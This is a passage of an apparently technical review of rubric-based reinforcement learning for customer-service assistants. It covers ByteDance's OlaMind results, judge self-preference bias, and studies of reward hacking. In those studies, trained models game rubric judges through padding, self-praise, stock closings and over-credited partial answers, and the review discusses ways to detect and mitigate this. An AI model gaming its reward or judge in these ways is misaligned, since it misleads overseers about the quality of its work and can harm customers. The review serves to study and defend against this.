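Removing a reward hurt its matching measure the most. The risk rate nearly tripled without the risk reward, and the hallucination rate more than doubled without the hallucination reward. Under the overall-score formula, these increases would lower the score by 2.1 and 2.5 points, somewhat more than the 1.76 points lost without the rubric. The comparison is rough because the two versions used different rewards, but it is consistent with how the rewards overlap. Without the rubric, three other rewards still cover compliance, tool use and dialogue quality, whereas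 without the hallucination detector, no other reward does the same check.

Removing the rubric also gives every remaining reward more influence, because GRPO rescales the total within each group. Hallucination, for example, accounts for 3 of the 10.2 points of range with the rubric and 3 of 9.2 without it. The total reward can't be used to judge which run went better, because the best possible total falls from 6.2 to 5.2 when the rubric is removed. The experiment therefore measures the value of adding a rubric to eight other rewards. It can't show how well a rubric would work in place of the three general marks.

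### How independent the grading is

OlaBench tests OlaMind on the same qualities that training rewarded, using the same kinds of judgement. For instance, the same hallucination detector produces both the training reward and the benchmark result. If the assistant learned to make things up in ways the detector misses, its measured hallucination rate would fall both in training and on the benchmark. Gao and colleagues cite their judges' agreement with human experts as evidence against gaming, but agreement on a sample of replies doesn't rule out errors that training has made more common.

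The model that judged dialogue quality, compliance and tool use was also OlaMind's starting point, and explicit criteria don't stop a judge from favouring its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve judges, partly on criteria that a program can verify. When a reply failed such a criterion, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if the judge had written it. On HealthBench, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. It affected negative criteria and criteria about communication more than those about accuracy, so dialogue quality is the least trustworthy of OlaMind's scores.

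The bias varies widely between models. On HealthBench, six of the twelve judges were clearly more lenient with their own replies, but four were clearly stricter. The bias is also hard to remove. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the writer's identity reduced the bias by only about 8%, and that removing the rubric didn't reduce it. In the tests by Pombal and colleagues, a panel of judges from different companies reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

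Self-preference probably doesn't explain OlaMind's whole lead. In Gao and colleagues' results, a version that started from Qwen3-14B scored 78.72, almost eight points above Gemini 3 Pro, and the judge's self-preference should not have favoured Qwen's style. But that version also trained on the judge's marks, so it may have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly.

Human raters provide a more independent check. In blind comparisons, they preferred the second-stage model to the starting model. The share of comparisons it won was 35.6 percentage points higher than the share it lost. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, it would have won about 63% and lost about 27%. The share of replies that passed as human rose from 47.5% to 60.5%. These results show that people noticed an improvement in conversation, but raters who judge how human a reply sounds may not notice a false deadline.

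The paper also gives one hallucination rate as 27.7% in one place and 32.7% in another. A difference of five percentage points changes the overall score by one point, which is more than half of the rubric's measured effect. This discrepancy doesn't cast doubt on the headline result of 83.64, which agrees with the reported hallucination rate of 19.7%.

### Tests on real customers

The live tests compared OlaMind with the language-model assistant that ByteDance was already using. One took place in community support and the other in a service for livestreams. The resolution rate is the share of service records in which the customer marked the problem as solved, and the transfer rate is the share of conversations that a human agent took over. All the changes are relative to the existing assistant:

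| | Resolution, community | Transfers, community | Resolution, livestream | Transfers, livestream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before reinforcement learning | +11.79% | −2.55% | +8.10% | −1.88% |
| Final model | +28.92% | −6.08% | +18.42% | −7.12% |

These changes are relative, so their effect on customers depends on the existing assistant's rates. If it had resolved 40% of community cases and transferred 20%, the final model would resolve about 52% and transfer about 19%.

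Fine-tuning on expert conversations alone produced about two fifths of the gain in resolution. The rest came from the later training, which combined two reinforcement learning stages, a second round of fine-tuning and all nine rewards. No live test compared a model trained with the rubric to one trained without it, so the tests measure the effect of the whole pipeline rather than the rubric's separate effect.

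Another reason not to credit the rubric with these gains is that the earlier version of the paper reports identical live results, but its reward formula contains no rubric. Unless that formula was incomplete, the model that served customers in these tests was not trained with a rubric.

The improvement was at least broad. ByteDance divided the community cases into 14 types of request, and resolution rose for all of them, by between 3.88% and 69.19%. Transfers fell for 12 types and rose slightly for the other two. The largest gain in resolution was for identity and compliance requests, where following the procedure matters most.

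Both measures have weaknesses. A customer who found the assistant pleasant may be more likely to mark a problem as solved, and an assistant can reduce transfers by not offering them. Neither measure would detect a case like Jake Moffatt's, in which a customer leaves satisfied with a promise that the company later refuses to keep. ByteDance has people audit a sample of live conversations every day, which could catch such cases, but the live results don't include how often the assistant broke rules.

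Meituan measured confirmed failures for another assistant, which handles food-delivery complaints in seven regions. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) set out to replace GPT-5.4 with an in-house model of 31 billion parameters, and ran the two side by side on live traffic. An external model inspects the conversations, and a failure counts only if an independent review confirms it. To train the assistant on its own failures, the researchers cut each conversation at the first wrong decision and write a correction. They then give the correction to a copy of the assistant and use that copy as the teacher in training the original.

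The failure rate fell from 6.42% after the initial fine-tuning on past conversations to 1.97% after five rounds of this training, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Customer satisfaction went from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4 to 1.7 above it. After the initial fine-tuning, the model completed more simulated cases than the untrained one but also had more confirmed failures, so counting only completed cases would have missed the increase in failures.

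Jiang and colleagues used no rubric reward, so their results can't show whether rubrics work. Their grading is more independent than ByteDance's, because the inspector isn't the model the assistant started from, and in simulation a record of executed actions shows whether a refund happened. The inspector isn't fully separate from training, though, because the same external model also helps write the corrections used there.

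## How models game rubric criteria and how to detect it

ByteDance's results don't show whether OlaMind partly learned to raise its judges' scores in ways that don't help customers. A rubric reward can rise without better service through over-crediting, where the training judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or through omission, where the judge applies every criterion correctly but the rubric leaves out something that matters. In the refund case, over-crediting occurs if the judge passes "explains why no refund is due" for a reply that only says returns have conditions. Omission occurs if no criterion covers invented facts about the warranty, so the assistant can add them without a penalty. A better judge reduces over-crediting but not omission.

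Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished over-crediting by the training judge from flaws in the rubric by grading replies in three ways. The training judge applied the rubric, three stronger judges applied the same rubric, and the stronger judges also compared whole replies without it. If the training judge gives credit that the stronger judges deny, it is over-crediting. If the stronger judges prefer the trained model when they use the rubric but the original model when they don't, the rubric is probably at fault. All the requests were medical or scientific questions.

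### Over-crediting with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO four times, using a weak and a strong training judge in each subject. Everything else in the training set-up stayed the same. The reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in training. To choose the training judges, the researchers compared several candidates with the majority verdict of the reference judges on 2,000 replies from the original model. Each cell gives the figure for medicine, then science:

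| Candidate judge | Same verdict | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (the strong judge) | 92.1% / 92.1% | 4.8% / 5.5% | 3.2% / 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% / 90.4% | 7.7% / 8.4% | 1.4% / 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% / 90.8% | 5.0% / 5.7% | 4.5% / 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (the weak judge) | 82.9% / 75.8% | 10.3% / 19.8% | 6.8% / 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% / 67.5% | 37.1% / 31.0% | 1.0% / 1.5% |

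Model size is a poor predictor of how well a model grades here. GPT-OSS-20B did nearly as well as a model six times as large, while Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly passed about a third of all criteria.

During training, the researchers graded replies to 300 test requests every 25 steps and calculated an exploitation rate. For request $i$ and criterion $k$ with weight $w_{ik}$, let $N_{ik}$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check. Let $J_{ik}$ be 1 if all three reference judges reject it. The rate is

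$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}\, J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}}$$

Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three reference judges reject the credit with weight 5. The rate is then 5/10, or 50%. Counting only new credits excludes mistakes the judge already made when grading the original model. Requiring all three reference judges to reject a credit keeps the count low, since credits that only two of them reject are left out.

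| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the model's new credits were ones that every reference judge rejected. It was hard to foresee this from the validation figure, because the judge had wrongly passed only 10% of medical criteria on the original model's replies. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern in medicine, starting near 39% and climbing by about 25 points, so a more capable assistant wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem.

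The rate can also rise without the judge making more mistakes. If 60 new credits are right and 40 are wrong, the rate is 40%. If learning slows and only 20 are right while 40 are still wrong, it is 67%. Part of the increase may therefore reflect a model that had stopped improving. But other evidence points to gaming. The weak judge's reward kept climbing after the reference judges' scores had levelled off. With the weak judge, the medical model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

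The reference judges make mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using an F1 score out of 100 that weights passes and failures equally. The reference judges scored 79.4 to 81.3, the weak judge 74.5 to 76.3, and the strong judge 80.1 to 80.2. By this test, the strong training judge is as good as the reference judges used to check it. Either could be wrong when they disagree, so the 15% to 28% of new credits that the reference judges rejected are probably not all gaming. The evidence against the weak judge is stronger, though the experts graded replies from older models rather than the trained ones.

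### Three recurring mistakes

The four training runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and every reference judge rejected it. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described the logic of each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of mistake were about equally common. The criteria and replies in this table are invented service examples:

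| Mistake | Share of cases | Invented criterion | Invented reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says that the return period has ended and gives the delivery date | "The return period for your headphones has ended." |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Asks the customer for the order number | "Return terms can vary from order to order." |
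| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Says that the 30 days run from delivery | "You have 30 days from the date of purchase." |

The most common specific mistake, at 32.9% of cases, was passing a criterion when only one of two required elements was present. The judges had explicit instructions to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, so a company can't rely on such an instruction to solve the problem. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and barely changed during training. A company could therefore look for these three patterns in its own judge before training begins.

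In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether a judge's credit depends on the required content. In one of their medical examples, the criterion requires the assistant to ask where the patient lives, but the judge passes a reply that only notes that guidelines differ by region. The researchers took 1,000 replies that had earned credit for a criterion in training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met that criterion. For comparison, GPT-5.5 also made versions with only generic statements deleted.

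| Judge | Credit kept after deleting the required content | Credit kept after deleting generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Some of the replies may have lacked the required content even before the deletion. Either way, both judges usually gave credit for content that was missing. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with each of these judges, the reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell. They trained only once per setting, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

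Stronger judges also give undeserved credit when grading agents that use tools. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples from research and coding. In one, the rubric requires the agent to read a file before editing it, but the judge passes an agent that didn't because it had just created the file. A judge could similarly excuse a skipped identity check if the customer had mentioned their name. In another example, the rubric requires output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, acting as the judge, accepts English because it matches the user's language. The judge replaced the written rule with a reasonable general habit, which is especially risky when the service policy is stricter than ordinary good manners.

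*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) is the closest example to service dialogue. It trained models to converse like people, using rewards from a 3-billion-parameter judge. The models learned to write very long turns, confirm details unnecessarily, ask superfluous questions and repeat earlier turns word for word. Some put several alternative replies in parentheses. The researchers blocked some of these tricks with filters and a reward for length, but the length reward led to new ones. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers hadn't used in training. Several would be easy to mistake for attentive service, especially the unnecessary confirmations and extra questions.

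### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Even with the strong judge, training made the medical model worse overall according to judges who didn't see the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare the original and trained models' replies to 500 requests. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Both comparisons had a clear majority winner on 432 requests. On 304 of these, the judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the original when they didn't.

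The judges who didn't see the rubric also rated each reply from 1 to 7:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges were told to rate a reply that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one, which may have contributed to the result. That standard is sensible for medicine, but it lowers the ratings of the kind of reply this training produces. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because any patient would care about factual errors.

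To find out why this happened, the researchers sorted nearly 13,000 criteria by type. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for avoiding something, such as errors or forbidden content, carried only 8.6%. After training, the model met 42.5% of the "include" criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the "avoid" criteria, down from 51.6%. The biggest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, perhaps because a model can add the same disclaimer to almost any answer.

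Replies also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When the model met more "include" criteria on a given request, its reply tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so longer replies seem to contain more errors because they make more claims.

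These links are correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics with a different mix, so they can't say how much of the damage the imbalance caused. Their test on HealthBench requests doesn't settle this either. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 there, but HealthBench's more balanced rubrics (76.1% and 22.5%) can't explain the smaller fall, because the test used the same trained model and the judges never saw those rubrics.

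*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a competing explanation, in which the weighted sum lets easy criteria compensate for a missed essential one. The two accounts are compatible, since compensation does the most harm when a rubric offers many easy points. That study also had judges compare replies without a rubric, in four fields. The figures give the original model's share of wins among comparisons with a clear winner, so a figure above 50% means that the judge usually preferred it to the model trained with a weighted sum:

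| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | GPT-5.6-luna as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| General dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The reversal in medicine therefore does not hold in every domain. In dialogue, the domain closest to customer service, both judges preferred the trained model, though GPT-5.6-luna only narrowly. In science, the judges disagreed almost completely, apparently about whether completeness justifies the extra length. Among the science answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred, at most 1% met a separate criterion against repetition and unhelpful material, compared with 35% to 42% of the original model's answers.

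Under Mahmoud and colleagues' classification, the refund rubric used earlier gives 14 of its 18 points of total weight, or 78%, to doing or including something. That share looks similar to HealthBench's, but 9 of the 14 points are for checking identity and looking up the order, so only 5 can be earned by adding text. A service rubric that scores tool calls from the log therefore gives the assistant less reason to pad its replies than a medical rubric does.

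### Planting a bias to see when gaming begins

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which weaknesses a judge has or when the model starts to use them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a known weakness. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

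where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score from 0 to 1, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen habit in the reply and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. Because the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the model began to collect the bonus instead of improving.

They counted gaming as having begun when two things were true at once. The average bonus had passed a threshold, and the habit appeared in a set share of the highest-scoring replies. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often. The model was Qwen3-4B, trained on either medical conversations or requests with detailed instructions:

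| Training data | What the planted bias rewarded | Odds ratio | Gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Polite or reassuring closings | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Medical | Closings with "feel free" | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| Medical | A fixed format | – | no gaming |
| Instructions | Words such as "empower" | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Instructions | A three-part format | 0.86 | step 301 |
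| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
| Instructions | Polite or reassuring closings | – | no gaming |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the habit was associated with good replies in the first 60 steps. It divides the odds of finding the habit in replies with a clean score above 0.5 by the odds of finding it in the rest, so 1 means no association. In both datasets, the model learned to exploit a bias earlier when the habit's odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a habit along with the good replies it appears in, until the model produces it often enough to benefit from the bonus. This pattern is plausible, but six cases are too few to establish it as a rule.

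In the two runs without gaming, the habit was probably too rare in that kind of task for the model to discover it, though longer training might have changed this. The medical model exploited polite closings within 68 steps, but they had no effect on the instruction-following model, so whether a judge's weakness does harm can depend on the task. Good service replies often end politely, which suggests that a service assistant would learn to exploit a bias toward polite closings early, but nobody has tested this.

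The size of the bonus affected when gaming began more than how fast the habit then spread. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the "feel free" habit began at steps 133, 91 and 70, then went from 20% to 60% of replies in 18 to 29 steps. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the bonus. This format was harder for Qwen3-4B to write. When asked directly, the model produced it in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other habits.

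Gaming also reduced real performance. The medical model trained with the self-praise bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. But a general test can miss such damage. The instruction-following model with the self-praise bias fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on IFBench, which tests instruction following, while its score barely changed on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole replies (10.3 before and 10.5 after).

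### Checking with a second judge

The simplest way to detect over-crediting during training is to have a second, stronger judge grade a sample at regular intervals. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), in which quality rose and then fell under a standard rubric reward, did this every 20 steps with a judge from a different model family. It tracked the second judge's score, the difference between the two judges' scores, and the share of criteria that the training judge passed but the second judge rejected.

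A change in the difference between the two judges' scores matters more than the size of the difference. Suppose the training judge always scores 0.10 too high. Its score might rise from 0.60 to 0.80 while the other judge's rises from 0.50 to 0.70, which leaves the difference at 0.10. If the other judge's score rises only to 0.52, a constant bias in either judge can't explain the wider difference, and the model has probably learned something that only the training judge scores higher.

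The second judge should come from a different model family than the training judge. In the medical experiment of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the training judge's family measured an 8.2-point loss in appropriateness and a 17.7-point gain in coverage from the weighted sum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured a 28.1-point loss and a 5.5-point gain. The related judge got the direction of both changes right, but its scores would have made the damage look tolerable.

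Checks need to be frequent at the start. When the researchers repeated that training and saved the model every 50 steps, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50, then more slowly to 23.8 by step 300. A company that first checked at step 300 would have missed the chance to stop early.

These checks can be inexpensive. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the training judge graded about a million replies (12,519 requests, 16 replies to each, five times over). If each call covers a whole rubric, three reference judges grading 300 replies at each of 19 checks would need about 17,000 calls, less than 2% of the training judge's total. Each call to a stronger judge costs more, but a company could reduce the cost by checking fewer replies or using one reference judge instead of three.

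The second judge can repeat the same mistake every time, so consistency is not a reason to trust it. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight repeated runs. The paper's more useful test compared the judge with human experts on over 3,400 pairs of replies and criteria.

### Measuring what the model has absorbed

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that doesn't need a second judge. It compares how the model writes with and without the rubric in front of it. The researchers put the rubric in the model's instructions, drew 10 replies to each of 300 test requests, and calculated how probable the model found those replies in each situation. The self-internalization gap is

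$$\Delta = \frac{1}{nK} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \left[ \ell^{\text{without}}_{ij} - \ell^{\text{with}}_{ij} \right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests, $K$ the number of replies to each, and $\ell$ the average log-probability per token of reply $j$ to request $i$, without or with the rubric. The gap is normally negative because the model is given the rubric when it generates the replies. If it is −0.4, each token is on average about two thirds as probable without the rubric ($e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$). A gap near zero means the model already writes as if it had been given the rubric.

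This works because the model writes much better replies when it can see the rubric. Before training, the reference judges gave its replies to medical requests 0.75 when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Its replies with the rubric stayed good throughout training, so they provide a stable target.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reference judges' score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the reference judges' highest score, and then levelled off or widened again. The weak judge's own reward peaked at or near the end, so a developer relying on it would have had no reason to stop earlier. In both science and medicine, the developer could have used the gap to choose an earlier version of the model.

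But the gap can't detect omissions, because it measures progress toward the rubric rather than good service. With the strong judge, it kept improving until the end of training, even though judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original medical model. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, and Mahmoud and colleagues tested it on written answers, not on conversations with tool calls.

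### An agent that reads the training logs

Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for gaming in the records of a training run. It has access to the requests, replies, rubrics and total scores at each step, but not the clean scores or the planted bonus. It compares early and late replies, identifies a habit that the reward might favour, and uses short programs to count how often the habit appears. It then narrows down the step at which the habit began to increase sharply.

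The agent detected gaming in all six runs where it occurred. Its estimates of the starting step were off by 4 to 16 steps in five runs and by 82 in the sixth, for a total error of 120 steps. The 82-step error was in the run with the three-part format, where gaming developed so gradually that its start ranges from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold used. The agent's estimate of 383 falls within that range.

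| Detector | Total error over six runs | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, using Qwen3.5-plus | 120 steps | 0 |
| General coding agent, using the same model | 198 steps | 0 |
| General coding agent, using Claude Opus | 274 steps | 0 |
| Monitor that reads 16 fixed checkpoints separately | 217 steps in the runs it detected | 3 |

The monitor with fixed checkpoints probably missed half the runs because a polite closing looks harmless in any single reply and only becomes suspicious when it appears in a growing share of the highest-scoring replies. The specialised agent costs about 5 cents per run, so a company could easily afford to use it on every training run.

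Its accuracy in real use is less certain. The evaluation left out the two runs without gaming, so it didn't measure false alarms. The agent also read complete logs after training had ended, when the habit was already obvious in the final replies, so in a live run it might notice the same habit later. It was less reliable at identifying the cause, and in the run that rewarded polite closings, it blamed padding with comments about the reply itself. A single planted habit with a bonus worth half the normal scale is also probably easier to find than several small biases at once.

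People can use the same approach without the agent. To find when gaming began, they need to compare checkpoints throughout the run, because the first and last alone can only show that it happened. In an early trial, a version of the agent that compared only those two put the start of gaming at step 631, the last checkpoint, although the behavior had taken hold around step 116.

### Comparing replies without the rubric

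Checks that rely on the rubric cannot find faults it leaves out, so a company also needs people or judges who don't see the rubric. They can compare the original and trained models' replies to the same request without knowing which model wrote which. Mahmoud and colleagues had judges assess every pair in both orders, since a judge may favour whichever reply comes first. They also asked for separate ratings of qualities such as accuracy and conciseness. These ratings are especially useful when judges disagree about the overall winner, as they did in science, because they show where the judges differ.

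For a service assistant, at least some of these comparisons should come from experienced human agents who know the service policy. They should also see the tool log, and the sample should again favour the highest-scoring replies. Some disagreement is normal. On HealthBench's physician-written criteria, the average physician scored 0.65 for agreement with other physicians, where 1 is perfect, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62.

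People become more consistent once they know what to look for. Five of the CHERRL researchers independently labelled 120 replies as showing no, weak or strong signs of a particular habit. All five agreed on 71% of the replies, and at least four agreed on 84%. They had read a definition of each habit, so this test doesn't show whether they would have noticed an unfamiliar one. A company could therefore ask agents to describe in their own words what bothers them about the trained model's replies, then count how often each complaint applies across checkpoints.

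Customer service also allows a check that medical questions don't, because many requests end with a definite change in a database. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses τ-bench's database check on retail and airline conversations to develop rubrics that help a judge predict the check's result from the transcript alone. The paper is about evaluating agents, and none of the training experiments on gaming described here used service conversations. But a company that trains with simulated customers could compare the judge's verdicts with the database at every checkpoint. If the judge increasingly gives credit for refunds that aren't in the database, the company has detected over-crediting without a second judge.

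## Making criteria harder to game

A company that finds its assistant gaming the reward can train for less time, change how the criteria count, rewrite them or improve the judge. These remedies range from changing only the training settings to collecting thousands of human labels. The evidence for them comes from medicine, science, questions about images and general instructions, not from customer service.

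### Stopping early and limiting length

The baseline runs in *Rubric Dropout* show how far performance can fall late in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on an ordinary rubric reward, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. On medical test requests, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the reference judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

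Using the copy of the model saved at the peak would have avoided the whole decline. This requires saved copies and a reference judge, but no change to the reward. However, the reference judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. Grading 1,000 medical replies every 20 steps adds up to 30,000 replies over 600 steps. That would cost as much as about 600,000 gradings by the training judge. A smaller sample costs less but makes the peak harder to find, because the scores fluctuate.

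Early stopping also depends on tracking the right score. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, coverage rose while appropriateness fell, so a company tracking only coverage would have seen no reason to stop.

Yu and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about images, saved it every 100 steps for 1,000 steps, and kept the version with the best average on 15 benchmarks. They reported results on the same 15 benchmarks, which slightly inflates the scores of every method they compared. A company should choose the version using one set of conversations and measure its quality on another.

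Yu and colleagues also gave zero reward to any reply over a maximum length, by default about 6,000 tokens. That limit stops runaway text but is so high that it would never affect a padded service reply. Cutting replies off at a limit without a penalty does even less to discourage length. In the science baseline of *Rubric Dropout*, every reply late in training ran until it hit the generation limit. A gradual penalty like ByteDance's suits service work better because it can start at the length of an ordinary reply.

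### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* proposes a change of about one line to the reward. At each training step, the method ignores a random share $f$ of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only on the steps when that criterion counts. With positive weights, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

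where $z_k$ is the verdict on criterion $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. The set of values $m_k$ is called the mask. The judge still grades the whole rubric in a single call, so the method needs no extra calls and the developer can keep recording the full score.

All replies to the same prompt must share one mask. Suppose a group contains two identical copies of Reply A from the refund case, which skips the identity check but does everything else. If the mask for the first copy keeps the identity check, the lookup and the explanation, that copy earns 7 of 12 points, or 0.58. If the mask for the second keeps the lookup, the explanation and brevity, it earns 9 of 9. GRPO would then reinforce one copy and discourage the other. A shared mask also gives every reply the same denominator, which cancels when GRPO computes the advantages.

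The researchers explain the effect in terms of noise. Let $\delta_k$ be a reply's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. If each criterion drops out independently, the reply's lead over the group, $u$, has

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k, \qquad \text{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

On average, dropout shrinks every lead by the same factor, and GRPO's normalisation removes that factor. But the variance depends on how the lead is spread across criteria. With $f = 0.5$, a 5-point lead that rests on one criterion has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. If the same lead comes from five criteria worth a point each, the standard deviation is only 1.1. The training signal is therefore noisier for replies that win through one criterion, as replies that use a trick often do. This explanation is presented as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

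Their main results for the 8-billion-parameter model follow. The late score is the reference judge's average over steps 400 to 600, and over-crediting is given as a share of all criteria:

| | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, peak score | 31.2% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Medicine, late score | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine, over-crediting | 40.4% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
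| Science, peak score | 67.5% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Science, late score | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, over-crediting | 37.3% | 29.8% | 29.5% |

Dropping half the criteria raised the late score by 2.0 points in medicine (before rounding) and 7.0 in science. Peak scores changed much less, so dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. Even with dropout, the science model lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600. A company that can check its model regularly would gain more from early stopping, since the baseline models' peak scores were higher than the dropout models' late scores in both fields. Dropout is more useful to a company that checks rarely or can't tell when to stop.

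Nearly every condition had only one training run. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter medical model trained twice with half the criteria dropped. Its late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, against a baseline of 23.2%, so only one run showed a gain, of 3.0 points. A 2.0-point gain in medicine could therefore be chance. The 7.0-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, and smaller science models also gained 2.1 to 5.3 points.

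The best dropout rate is uncertain for the same reason. In medicine, rates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% changed the late score by +0.6, +1.0, +0.4, +2.0 and −0.5 points, respectively. The researchers think the score fell at 60% because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes a reply good. Their medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, so half a rubric still covered a lot. The refund rubric has only six, so dropping half would leave three.

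Essential rules should be exempt from dropout. When a training step drops the identity check, Reply A, which did not verify the customer, earns 11 of 11 points, while Reply B, which did, earns 4. That step reinforces the breach more strongly than it would with the full rubric. The researchers suggest setting a separate dropout rate for each criterion, with zero for those that must always count, but they did not test this. A gate based on the tool log could also stay active at every step.

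### Dropping near-duplicates together

Random dropout works poorly when several criteria reward the same behavior. Suppose a service rubric has separate criteria for politeness, a courteous tone and respect for the customer. If each drops out independently with probability 0.5, all three disappear only one time in eight ($0.5^3$), and a stock courtesy phrase keeps earning credit the rest of the time. Block dropout drops the three as one unit, so with the same probability they all disappear half the time.

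The researchers form the blocks once, before training. They convert each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, link criteria whose lists are similar enough, and split any block that grows too large. Across two fields and three model sizes, block dropout raised the late score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout at the same rate and reduced over-crediting by 1.3 to 3.4 points.

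The largest gain from block dropout, 2.8 points, again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, but it depends on which runs are compared. Each method was run twice on this model. The reported gain is from the later pair of runs, where block dropout scored 25.9% and ordinary dropout 23.1%. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2% to 25.1%. The other five comparisons all favour block dropout, but each rests on one run per method.

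Criteria with similar wording can set different requirements. An automatic method might put "Verifies identity before lookup" and "Looks up the correct order" in one block because they share a topic, so a developer should read through the blocks before using them.

### When reweighting makes decay worse

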